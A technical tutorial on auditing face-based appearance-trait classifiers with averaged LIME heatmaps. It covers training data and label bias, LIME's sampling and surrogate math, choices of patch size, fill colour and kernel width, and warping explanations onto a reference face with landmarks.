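# Using averaged LIME heatmaps to audit which facial regions drive an appearance-trait classifier

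## Trait classifiers, local explanations and the question a heatmap answers

An appearance-trait classifier is a computer model that takes a photograph of a face and predicts how people would judge the person's character or appeal, such as how attractive, competent or trustworthy they look. Such a judgment, made from the face alone, is called a trait impression. The model's output can be a class or a score on a scale. To find out which parts of the face drive the output, an auditor can use LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which hides patches of one photograph, records how the output changes and estimates how much each patch contributed. Aligning the results for many faces to a common layout and averaging them produces an averaged heatmap, which shows the regions the classifier tends to rely on.

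Such models are already in wide use. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells beauty advice, count several dozen apps and websites that claim to rate users' looks, some with more than 7 million downloads. They also asked four general-purpose AI models to rate 102 photographs that 2,513 people had already rated. The models ranked the faces much as the people did, but gave higher scores within a narrower range. For an auditor, a general-purpose model prompted for a score is also an appearance-trait classifier, even if nobody trained it to be one.

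### How a trait classifier is made

Developers collect photographs, ask people to rate each face for a trait, average the ratings and fit a model that predicts the average from the image. If $R$ people rate face $i$, and person $j$ gives it the score $r_{ij}$, the label is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} r_{ij}$$

and training adjusts the model $f$ until $f(x_i)$, its output for photograph $x_i$, lies close to $y_i$ across the training set.

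The model often starts as a network already trained for another task. In *Analyzing VGG-19's Bias in Facial Beauty Prediction*, Fernandes, Soares and Arantes (2024) took VGG-19, a network built to sort photographs into 1,000 object classes, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They had 6,848 rated faces from four databases. When they trained only the new layer, the predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.76. After they trained every layer, the correlation on unseen faces reached 0.86.

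Another route leaves the borrowed network alone and uses it to turn each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, used a network trained to recognise people, which gives 128 numbers per face. Writing $e_i$ for the embedding of face $i$, they chose weights $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot e_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

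where the second term keeps the weights small. They fitted one such model for each of 14 attributes, on only 183 neutral portraits of white people. On other datasets the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, against 0.38 for models that used 30 measurements of facial geometry. The weights $w$ are no help in locating anything on the face, because none of the 128 numbers belongs to a particular spot. That is one reason to use a method like LIME, which needs only the photograph and the final output.

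A trait classifier's output can track traits other than the one it is named for. The model that Keles and colleagues fitted to ratings of femininity also predicted how competent, aggressive or criminal people judged a face to be. In one test set, their trustworthiness model predicted judgments of femininity and criminality better than it predicted judgments of trustworthiness. A heatmap for "trustworthy" may therefore largely reflect some other impression that raters associate with trust.

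### What the labels record

The usual training set for attractiveness is SCUT-FBP5500, which Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name. It contains 5,500 frontal photographs of people aged 15 to 60 with neutral expressions: 2,000 Asian female faces, 2,000 Asian male, 750 Caucasian female and 750 Caucasian male. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27, all of them Asian according to Fernandes and colleagues, scored the faces from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues call the average of the 60 scores the ground truth. For most faces, the individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7, so the standard error of the average is below a tenth of a point. The label therefore precisely measures what this group of young raters thought, but it does not measure what older raters, or raters elsewhere, would have thought.

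The dataset is still the benchmark. In *DisFace3DNet*, Rao, Luximon and Zhang (2026) trained and tested on it, and they interpret their scores only within the population and rating context it represents.

CelebA, the other common source, has yes-or-no labels. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, took about 200,000 photographs of some ten thousand celebrities and had a professional labelling company mark 40 attributes on each, including eyeglasses, moustaches and "Attractive". Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, could find no account of how the company had decided on the labels, so they measured how consistent such labels can be. Two annotators, working independently on 1,000 of the images, disagreed about eyeglasses 3 times and about "Attractive" 377 times. They disagreed about "High Cheekbones"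 512 times, roughly as often as if both had guessed at random. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face pictures in CelebA. In 482 of those pairs, only one copy is labelled "Attractive".

Liu and colleagues' classifier matched CelebA's "Attractive" label 81 per cent of the time, while the two annotators matched each other 62 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because the annotators did not work for the company that labelled CelebA, but it suggests that the classifier learned that company's labelling habits more than a standard that any two people would share.

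Disagreement of this kind is common. Grandas and colleagues cite two studies that attribute roughly 60 per cent of the variance in attractiveness ratings to shared taste and the remaining 40 to individual taste. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* cites work on impressions of trustworthiness, dominance and youthful attractiveness in which differences between raters explained about 23 per cent of the variance and differences between faces about 15. These estimates divide the variance in different ways, so they are not exactly comparable, but in both a large share depends on the person doing the rating. Averaging the ratings removes that share from the label. Some developers try to allow for this subjectivity. For example, the model in *Knowing You at First Glance* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) predicts apparent personality types and is trained with a method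 meant to cope with noisy and subjective annotations.

Even if all the raters agreed, they would still be reporting an impression. Keles and colleagues state that their models predicted how viewers judge the faces, not what the people shown are like. A high "competence" score means the face resembles faces that raters called competent-looking.

### From one prediction to a summary of the model

A local explanation concerns a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, illustrates this with a model that predicts flu for one patient. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The weight on each symptom is an attribution, a number that measures how much one part of the input raised or lowered one output. In a photograph, the parts are patches of pixels, and a heatmap colours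 each patch by its attribution.

A summary of a model's behaviour over many inputs cannot replace an explanation of a single prediction, or vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters to the model in general may not matter in a given case, and that the reverse is also true. For example, spectacles might strongly affect a classifier's output, but they would not appear in the explanation of a face without them.

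An averaged heatmap summarizes a set of local explanations. A textbook section, *2.3 Scope of Interpretability*, gives two ways to explain a group of predictions. One is to apply a global method to the group as if it were the whole dataset. The other is to explain each prediction separately, then list or aggregate the results. Ribeiro and colleagues preferred a list, and devised a procedure that picks a few representative explanations for a person to read. Averaging combines the explanations into one image, so a reader can no longer examine individual cases, and the image describes only the faces that went into it.

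### Where, which property, and with what effect on people

An auditor may want to know where on the face the classifier is sensitive, which property it uses there (shape, colour, make-up, expression), or whether people fare differently as a result. A heatmap directly addresses the first question. If hiding the mouth lowers the score, something in the mouth area supported it. Even this modest finding can be surprising, because classifiers don't necessarily rely on the regions that people look at. *The differences in essential facial areas for impressions* (Sano, Shi and Kawabata, 2024) compared human eye movements with heatmaps for deep learning models of attractiveness, dominance and sexual dimorphism (how masculine or feminine a face looks), and found that the people and the models used different features as cues.

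It is much harder to establish which property the classifier uses inside a highlighted region. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give an example from an age classifier. The classifier predicted a different age for each of three faces, but all three heatmaps highlighted the eyes, so the cases look the same from the heatmaps alone. Using a method that also identifies the visual concepts inside the network, the researchers traced the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, the middle one to the visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows, and the oldest to wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs.

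The same confusion can arise with trait classifiers. Liu and colleagues found that "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup" fell into one group when they clustered the weights of their CelebA model, so a bright patch over the lips could reflect lipstick, lip shape or both. *FairViT-GAN* (2025), a paper on a beauty predictor, presents heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's internal gradients, and reports that they often highlight skin blemishes or unflattering light. The paper's interpretation that the blemish, rather than the cheek around it, lowered the score would need a separate test, because the maps show only location.

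Some image properties aren't confined to one region, so a heatmap can't locate them. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of present or absent patches can explain the prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that heatmaps make it hard to separate concepts that overlap in the image, such as background texture and a colour cast. Skin tone and lighting pose this problem on every face.

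Other designs examine properties directly. Rao and colleagues built a beauty predictor whose score is the sum of seven terms, for facial shape, skin, hair, light, background, expression and pose. Skin, hair and shape accounted for most of the variation in its predictions, but this result applies only to their model, not to another classifier that an auditor has to examine. Fernandes and colleagues instead edited the photographs, and found that their model scored feminised versions of both men's and women's faces above masculinised ones.

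To find out whether outcomes differ between groups, an auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, what score they received and what someone did with that score. A heatmap shows none of this. Two groups can have identical maps and very different average scores, for example when the classifier relies on the eyes in both groups but systematically scores one group's eyes lower.

### Three things people mean by "bias"

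Much confusion in this area comes from the several meanings of "bias". *Biased labels* are ratings that reflect the raters' stereotypes or the taste of a narrow group. *Four dimensions characterize attributions from faces* notes that trait judgments from faces may reveal more about our biases and stereotypes than about people's traits. The more closely a classifier fits such labels, the more completely it reproduces their bias, so high accuracy does not show that the classifier is unbiased.

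*Reliance on an irrelevant cue* means that a classifier's output depends on something that should not count for the task. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy, partly by using the word "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. With faces, relevance depends on what the classifier is for. Lighting is a relevant input for a model that predicts how people will rate a photograph, but not for one that an employer uses to compare the people in the photographs.

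*Group disparity* is a difference between demographic groups in a classifier's scores, selection rates or errors. It can arise even when the classifier's outputs match the labels. Grandas and colleagues note in their review of the psychology that both men and women tend to rate female faces as more attractive, and a model that reproduces this pattern will give women higher scores on average. An attractiveness classifier with equal average scores for every demographic group would still sort people by appearance. Gulati, Lepri and Oliver (2024) argue in *Lookism* that computer vision research has concentrated on gender, race and age and neglected lookism, the unequal treatment of people according to their looks.

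### The order of work

An audit starts by choosing the question and the model output to explain. For a model trained on CelebA, the output would be the probability of "Attractive", and for one trained on SCUT-FBP5500 it would be the score itself. If the model has several classes, each needs its own explanation. The auditor then chooses the faces, which should resemble the photographs the classifier will be used on. SCUT-FBP5500 contains frontal faces with neutral expressions, so a heatmap computed on it cannot show how a smile affects the classifier's output.

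The auditor then runs LIME on each face, aligns the results to a standard layout called the reference face, and averages them. Before interpreting the average, the auditor needs to check its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier computes. Comparisons between traits, groups or models make sense only for maps that pass this check. The auditor tests for bias last. This requires photographs edited to change one property at a time, as well as scores, decisions and errors broken down by group, none of which the heatmap provides.

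## Computing a LIME explanation for one face

LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so the procedure is the same for a network trained on attractiveness ratings and for a commercial service that returns only a score. The steps here follow the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues and Ribeiro's Python package, lime. The package differs from the paper in several details, some of which change the resulting map. The defaults below come from the package's documentation and from *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), a mathematical analysis of the image version.

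### From photograph to attribution weights

LIME first divides the photograph $x$ into $d$ superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. Every pixel $u$ belongs to exactly one patch $J_j$. The LIME package uses quickshift by default, which treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, and groups nearby points. The kernel size setting makes the patches larger or smaller, but the user does not choose how many there are.

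LIME then draws random masks $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, where $z_j = 1$ if patch $j$ stays visible and $z_j = 0$ if LIME hides it. The package draws 1,000 masks, keeping each patch independently with probability 1/2. In the 2016 paper, LIME instead picks how many patches to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. This produces many nearly complete faces, whereas the package's masks almost always hide about half of the patches.

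Each mask becomes an image. Visible patches keep their own pixels, and hidden patches take theirs from a fill image $\bar{x}$:

$$x_u(z) = z_j\, x_u + (1 - z_j)\, \bar{x}_u \quad \text{for every pixel } u \text{ in patch } j$$

Ribeiro and colleagues turned hidden patches grey, but the LIME package by default fills each hidden patch with its average colour. The classifier $f$ then scores each masked image, which gives $y_i = f(x(z_i))$ for mask $i$.

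Some masked images resemble the original more than others do, so LIME weights them by closeness:

$$\pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z_i)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad D(z_i) = 1 - \sqrt{1 - t_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the share of patches that mask $i$ hides, and $D$ is the cosine distance between that mask and the mask that shows everything. The kernel width $\nu$, 0.25 by default, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. At that width, the weight is 0.98 for an image with a tenth of its patches hidden, 0.50 with half hidden, and 0.02 with nine tenths hidden. The paper's kernel has the same exponential form, but for images it uses the distance between pixel values.

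The last step fits the surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near this one photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues write the general objective as

$$\underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is a family of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For images, $g$ is linear and $\mathcal{L}$ is a weighted squared error:

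$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \big(y_i - g(z_i)\big)^2$$

In the paper, $\Omega$ is zero if at most $K$ coefficients are nonzero, and infinite otherwise. Solving the resulting problem exactly is impractical, so the researchers selected $K$ patches with the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fitted ordinary least squares to those patches. By default, the package keeps every patch and uses ridge regression with the penalty $\lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$, where $\lambda = 1$. With 1,000 samples and around 100 patches, this penalty is small enough that Garreau and Mardaoui set it to zero in their analysis.

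The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution weight of patch $j$, positive if showing the patch tends to raise the output and negative if it tends to lower it. By default, the package's display function shows only the five most positive patches. That is fine for looking at one photograph, but an auditor averaging many faces needs all the weights, including the negative ones. Gaya-Morey, Ramis and colleagues (2024) explained twelve networks that classify facial expressions in *Assessing the Efficacy of Deep Learning Approaches for Facial Expression Recognition*, but they kept only the positive weights, so their maps cannot show which regions counted against an expression.

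### An example with three patches

Suppose that a face has only three patches, for the eyes, mouth and nose, and that a trait classifier computes

$$f = 0.1 + 0.4\,\text{eyes} + 0.2\,\text{mouth} + 0.2\,\text{eyes} \cdot \text{mouth}$$

where each name stands for 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The last term is an interaction, an extra 0.2 that appears only when the eyes and mouth are both visible. Three patches allow eight masks. If all eight have the same weight and there is no penalty, least squares gives 0.5 for the eyes, 0.3 for the mouth, 0 for the nose and an intercept of 0.05.

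| Eyes | Mouth | Nose | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The eyes' weight is the classifier's mean output over the four masks that show the eyes minus its mean output over the four that hide them, which is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The mouth's weight, calculated the same way, is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

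A linear surrogate has no term for "both visible", so the fit spreads the interaction across the eyes weight, the mouth weight and the intercept. The closest linear substitute for eyes · mouth over these eight masks is ½ eyes + ½ mouth − ¼. Multiplied by 0.2, this adds 0.1 to each weight and subtracts 0.05 from the intercept. The surrogate is off by 0.05 on every mask, including the full face, where it predicts 0.85 and the classifier outputs 0.90. Drawing more masks would not reduce this error, because the fit already includes all eight possible masks.

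The even split can mislead someone who reads 0.5 as the eyes' contribution to this face. Hiding only the eyes lowers the output by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, while hiding them when the mouth is already hidden lowers it by 0.4. The weight of 0.5 is the average of those two effects. When the same eight masks are weighted by closeness using the package's default kernel, still with no penalty, the weights become about 0.55 for the eyes and 0.35 for the mouth, and the prediction for the full face rises to 0.88. The kernel gives more weight to masks that show more of the face, and the interaction is present more often in those masks.

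### What the weights converge to

Because LIME draws its masks at random, two runs on the same photograph give slightly different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of masks grows, the weights settle around fixed values, and they derived a formula for those values. It is simplest when the kernel is so wide that every mask counts equally:

$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x(z)) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x(z))]\big)$$

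With fair coin tosses, the weight for patch $j$ equals the average output with the patch visible minus the average output with it hidden, as in the example. These averages are over random masks, so the weight mostly describes how the classifier responds to faces with about half their patches covered. The explanation is therefore "local" only in a rather loose sense, which is easy to forget when the heatmap is drawn over an intact face.

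The formula also implies that an all-or-nothing feature fades from the map as the patches get smaller and the feature spans more of them. For example, a detector might output 1 if a certain shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape spans $p$ patches and hiding any of them destroys it, each of them gets a weight of $1/2^{p-1}$. (Garreau and Mardaoui write that the share is about $1/2^p$, but their formula, their one-patch result and the three-patch example above all give $1/2^{p-1}$.) The shape's combined weight is therefore 1 if it spans two patches, 0.75 if it spans three and only 0.31 if it spans five.

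For a linear classifier, whose output is a sum of pixel values $x_u$ multiplied by coefficients $a_u$, the limit is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} a_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

at any kernel width. In words, a patch's weight depends on how strongly the classifier uses its pixels and on how far those pixels differ from the fill. This second factor is the source of most problems with fill colours.

If a classifier's output is the sum of two parts, its LIME weights are the sums of the weights for each part, except for sampling noise and a small effect of the penalty. The score from Rao and colleagues' beauty predictor is the sum of seven terms, so an auditor could explain each term separately and add the maps.

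The exact formulas for linear models and simple shape detectors do not apply to deep networks. To test how useful the linear formula still is, Garreau and Mardaoui replaced each network with a linear approximation built from its average gradients along the path from the fill image to the original. For this approximation, the formula gives the same result as integrated gradients, another explanation method, summed over each patch. They compared the top five patches from LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 images per model, scoring the overlap from 0 (no patch in common) to 1 (the same five). The average overlap was 0.99 for a very small object classifier and 0.35 to 0.43 for three large ones, against roughly 0.05 for a random choice. The similarity is therefore weaker in large networks, and it disappears for random forests, because their gradient is zero everywhere but LIME still produces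 weights for them.

Given enough masks, LIME converges to a stable, well-defined result about partly hidden images, but this limit may not describe the classifier well. Each classifier has to be tested to see whether a linear surrogate fits well enough to be useful. The package returns a first indication of fit, $R^2$, which is the share of variance in the masked scores that the surrogate explains. In the three-patch example, it is 0.97.

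### Patch size

Studies of faces have used different patch sizes. One study of six trait models used 300 superpixels per face, small enough to isolate a pupil, and 5,000 samples. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used about 30 superpixels and 1,000 samples for their expression classifiers. In *Understanding How CNNs Recognize Facial Expressions*, del Castillo Torres, Roig-Maimó and colleagues (2022) used 50 superpixels for a network that classifies the expressions of computer-generated characters. Its input is 128 pixels square, so an average patch covers about 18 by 18 pixels. They point out that the user normally controls only the resolution of the patches, not where the borders fall, and that one important facial feature may be split between several patches.

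Large superpixels mix facial regions. If one covers both an eye and the eyebrow above it, the auditor cannot determine which of them mattered, however many samples LIME uses. It is worth checking for this problem by drawing the superpixel borders over a few dozen face photographs before computing anything else.

When patches are small, hiding one barely changes the output, so the true weights are small and random noise can exceed them. The usual sign is a speckled map in which neighbouring patches on the same cheek have opposite signs and the pattern changes with the random seed. Small patches also reduce the weight of all-or-nothing features. By the calculation above, a mouth that spans ten patches and affects the output only when all ten are visible would get a combined weight of about 0.02 instead of 1.

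Superpixels follow colour contrast rather than anatomy. If the lips and surrounding skin have similar colours, the algorithm may put part of the lip and part of the cheek into one patch, while on another face it separates them. Beards, shadows and make-up also move the borders. If contrast differs systematically between two groups of faces, the patches will too, and a later comparison of the groups' maps will partly reflect the segmentation. The package accepts any segmentation function, so an auditor can avoid this by supplying patches defined by facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, or a regular grid on aligned faces. These patches follow the edges in each photograph less closely, but each one corresponds to the same region on every face.

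Quickshift involves some randomness. The package has one random seed for the segmentation and another for the masks. Unless the auditor fixes both, a repeated run may change the patches as well as the sampled masks.

### Fill colour

LIME hides a patch of the face to estimate how the classifier would respond without it. Because every pixel must have some colour, LIME can only replace the patch with something else, and the choice of replacement slightly changes what is being measured.

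By default, the package fills a hidden patch with the patch's own average colour, which works poorly on uniform patches. Chaves, in *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, gives the example of a photograph of a tarantula that lies inside a single dark superpixel. Filled with its average colour, the spider is still a black spider shape, and the object classifier still has "tarantula" among its top five predictions. LIME therefore did not highlight that superpixel. On a face, this error is most likely in smooth patches, such as the forehead and cheeks, where a weight near zero may mean only that the fill changed almost nothing.

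The linear formula shows that the map can be blank even when a classifier depends entirely on skin brightness. Suppose that a classifier adds up the brightness of all the skin pixels. Replacing a patch with its average colour leaves that sum unchanged, so every masked image gets the same score and every weight is zero.

A fixed dark fill, which Gaya-Morey and colleagues used, removes the patch's colour but changes light skin more than dark skin. Suppose a cheek has an average brightness of 0.8 on one face and 0.3 on another, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a linear classifier treats both cheeks identically. With a black fill, the first cheek gets a weight 2.7 times as large as the second. Someone comparing the two maps might conclude that the classifier relies more on the cheeks of light-skinned people, although the whole difference comes from the fill. A white fill would reverse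 the error. With either fill, the auditor should suspect this problem if the size of the weights follows the brightness of the photographs.

Chaves tested seven other colour rules and one generative method on twelve photographs for which the default had failed. These photographs came from a search through thousands of images of objects and animals, so they can't be used to estimate how often the default fails. The best colour rule, which worked on eleven of the twelve, filled the hidden patch with the median of the neighbouring patches' average colours. On a face, this rule has the advantage of covering an eye or a mouth with something close to the person's own skin colour. It barely changes a patch in the middle of a cheek, because the neighbouring patches are also cheek.

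The generative method, inpainting, uses a second model to fill the hidden region with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. It worked on all twelve photographs but took about six minutes per image instead of one on the same machine. Inpainting can also restore the feature that LIME is meant to remove, as when one of the models Chaves tried rebuilt a lion instead of erasing it. A model trained on faces would probably paint new eyes over the hidden ones, and the weight would then reflect the difference between this person's eyes and invented eyes, rather than between this person's eyes and none.

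The choice of fill also matters on ordinary images. On 500 photographs that the object classifier had labelled correctly, the five top patches under the default fill and under the neighbour rule had an average overlap slightly above 0.4, or about three shared patches out of five. Across photographs, the overlap ranged from all five patches to none. These were not faces, but the result justifies computing explanations for a small sample with two different fills. If a region is prominent under only one of them, its prominence depends on the fill, and the auditor cannot yet attribute the region's weight to the classifier.

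Every artificial fill also produces faces with holes in them, which the classifier was not trained on. Chaves cites work by Agarwal and Nguyen in which LIME covered rectangular patches with grey. About a fifth of the masked images had one of only three classes as their top prediction, and one of these was "jigsaw puzzle". A trait classifier has no such class to reveal the problem and returns only a score, which may partly reflect the masking. Plotting the masked scores against the share of hidden patches can help detect this. If the score drops to the same low value as soon as a few patches are hidden, whichever they are, the classifier is responding to the masking itself.

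### Samples and kernel width

With equally weighted masks, the standard error of an attribution weight is roughly $2s/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of masks and $s$ is the typical gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's prediction. If $s$ is 0.2, the error is about 0.013 with 1,000 masks and 0.006 with 5,000. Either error is negligible for a weight of 0.5. But if the same effect is spread evenly over ten small patches, each has a weight of 0.05, and an error of 0.013 is about a quarter of that. Finer patches therefore need more masks. The study with 300 superpixels drew about 17 masks per patch, and the one with 30 drew about 33.

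Garreau and Mardaoui give a formal guarantee, but it is no help in choosing a number. For the weights to lie within $\epsilon$ of their limit with probability $1 - \eta$, it is enough that $n$ exceeds a constant times

$$\epsilon^{-2}\, d^{7}\, e^{4/\nu^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

At the default kernel width, the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. The researchers describe the control as poor when there are many patches or the kernel is narrow. In practice, an auditor runs the same face several times with different seeds and increases $n$ until the map stops changing.

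Computing time limits the number of masks. Chaves needed about three minutes per image on a laptop for 1,000 masks with InceptionV3, a large object classifier. At that rate, 1,000 faces take 50 hours, or more than ten days with 5,000 masks each. A graphics processor or a smaller network shortens this considerably.

The kernel width is meant to control how local the explanation is, but it does this poorly with coin-toss masks, which rarely leave a face nearly complete. If a face has 30 patches, a random mask hides three or fewer only about four times in a million, so a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no nearly complete face except the original photograph. Narrowing the kernel only reduces the weights of the masks already sampled. At a width of 0.05, a mask that hides half of the patches has a weight of less than one in ten million, and the combined weight of 1,000 masks is less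 than 1. The ridge penalty then dominates and pulls the coefficients towards zero. An auditor who wants a more local explanation should change the sampling so that masks hide fewer patches, or return to the scheme in the original paper.

Default kernel widths differ between software packages. dianna's *lime_image* wraps Ribeiro's code but uses a default kernel width of 25 instead of 0.25, and 5,000 samples instead of 1,000. Cosine distance never exceeds 1 here, so at a width of 25 every mask has a weight above 0.999 and the kernel has practically no effect. According to the documentation of eli5, another explanation library, changing the size of the neighbourhood can even produce opposite explanations. Readers therefore need more than "we used LIME with default settings" to reproduce a map.

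Cosine distance can also be misleading because it counts patches and ignores their size. Hiding a tiny patch at the corner of an eye moves an image as far from the original as hiding the whole background. visualime's *Image Segmentation* page advises against cosine distance when the segmentation method produces patches of very different sizes, and recommends computing distances between the images themselves. deel-ai's *LIME* also lets the user measure similarity in the original input space. Using patches of similar size largely avoids the problem.

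### Which output to explain

In the lime documentation, the classifier function returns a matrix of probabilities, with a row for each image and a column for each class. If a model outputs a single attractiveness score, the auditor can return the scores as a matrix with one column. The weights are then in points on the rating scale instead of probabilities.

By default the package explains the five classes with the highest probabilities and ignores any list of classes that the user has supplied. An auditor who plans to average across faces should explain the same class for every face. Suppose that a classifier has two outputs, "Attractive" and "not attractive", and that the auditor always takes the explanation for the top class. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the weights for one class are the negatives of the weights for the other. A mouth that raises the probability of "Attractive"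 would get a positive weight on faces that the classifier calls attractive and a negative weight on the others, and these weights would partly cancel in the average.

These classifiers usually compute a raw score $s$ and convert it to a probability with the logistic function $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. LIME can explain either number if the auditor has access to both, but the maps differ. If hiding the eyes lowers the raw score by 1 on two faces, the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27 on a face that starts at $s = 0$, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 on one that starts at $s = 4$. The classifier relied on the eyes equally in both cases, but the first face gets a weight about eight times as large. An average of probability maps therefore mostly reflects faces with probabilities near 0.5. This may be what the auditor wants if someone uses the classifier to accept or reject people at a cut-off near 0.5.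 The raw score is better for a general picture of which regions the classifier uses. Very faint maps for all the most confident predictions are a sign that the logistic function has flattened the differences.

Some services return only a yes or no, or a whole number from 1 to 10. Ribeiro and colleagues allow a yes-or-no output, and the regression still works, but most masks then leave the output unchanged and a few change it by a full step. This increases the gap $s$ between the output and the surrogate, so the regression requires more samples.

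### Aligning the face before masking it

For most face classifiers, a separate program first prepares the photograph by finding the face, rotating it until the eyes are level, cropping it and resizing it. Gaya-Morey and colleagues did this before applying LIME. They located 68 landmarks on each face and computed the rotation from the centres of the two eyes.

The order matters because the alignment program depends on the same regions that LIME hides. If LIME masks an eye in the original photograph, the program may get the angle wrong, crop a different rectangle or find no face at all. The classifier's output then changes for reasons unrelated to how it uses eyes, but LIME still gives the eyes a large weight. The signs of this problem are crops that shift from one masked image to the next and missing scores for some masks. Saving a few dozen of the crops that reach the classifier is a quick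 way to check.

The auditor can avoid this by aligning the photograph once, segmenting and masking the aligned crop at the network's input size, and sending the masked images straight to the network. The explanation then covers only the network and can't show, for example, that the detector often misplaces the crop on faces with head coverings. An auditor assessing a complete product therefore needs to test detection and alignment separately. With a commercial service, the auditor often can't bypass the alignment. Sending aligned crops reduces the problem, but the auditor should still count the masked images in which the service found no face and report that number with the map.

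## Combining many explanations into one face map

LIME produces one set of attribution weights per photograph. The simplest way to combine them is to give each pixel the weight of its superpixel and average the resulting maps pixel by pixel. This works only if a given pixel position falls on the same part of every face.

### Why pixel positions do not match

In most collections of photographs, the same pixel falls on different parts of different faces. For example, an eye might be 20 pixels wide and have a weight of 0.4 on every face, while its horizontal position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 pixels. The pixel at the eye's average position then lies on the eye in only about half of the photographs, so the averaged weight there is 0.2. The rest of the weight spreads over the temple and the bridge of the nose, which may not affect the classifier. A cheek 60 pixels wide,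 with the same weight and variation, would have an averaged weight of 0.38 at its centre. Misalignment therefore blurs the map and makes small features look less important than large ones.

In *An Explainable Model-Agnostic Algorithm for CNN-based Biometrics Verification*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2023) studied two face verification models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. They averaged LIME maps over two sets of 8,631 photographs without moving the facial features to common positions. In one set, the average face was blurred around the eyes and mouth, which suggested that some people were not facing the camera, and the heatmap spread to the left and right. When the researchers sorted the faces by pose and flipped them so that everyone looked left, the averaged heatmap turned left too.

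Most face classifiers require each photograph to be rotated until the eyes are level. This aligns the eyes, but the mouth still sits lower on a long face than on a round one, and a turned head still moves the nose sideways.

### Moving each explanation with landmarks

*Analysis of Gender Differences in Facial Expression Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Manresa-Yee, Ramis and Buades, 2023) warps each explanation from a classifier of six facial expressions to fit one reference face, so that the explanations can be combined. A landmark detector first marks 68 points on the photograph, along the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. The method then adds 17 points along the top of the image and one in each corner, for a total of 89. The reference face has the same 89 points in fixed positions.

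Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of joining points while avoiding very thin triangles, then divides the image into triangles with the landmarks as corners. Each triangle in the photograph has a counterpart on the reference face. For every pixel $p'$ of the reference face, the program finds the triangle that contains it, with corners $v'_1, v'_2, v'_3$, and writes the pixel as a mixture of the corners:

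$$p' = a\,v'_1 + b\,v'_2 + c\,v'_3, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the pixel's barycentric coordinates. The same mixture of the matching corners in the photograph gives the corresponding point there:

$$p = a\,v_1 + b\,v_2 + c\,v_3$$

The program copies the LIME value at $p$ to $p'$. For example, if the reference triangle has corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the pixel (2, 3) has the coordinates 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the matching corners in the photograph are (5, 5), (25, 9) and (7, 25), the pixel takes its value from the point (9.6, 11.8) in the photograph. The program starts from the reference pixels because mapping the photograph's pixels onto the reference face would leave some reference pixels without values wherever a triangle grows.

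The last step is to average the transformed explanations. Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, write it as

$$H = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{X_i \in A} T(L_i, X_i)$$

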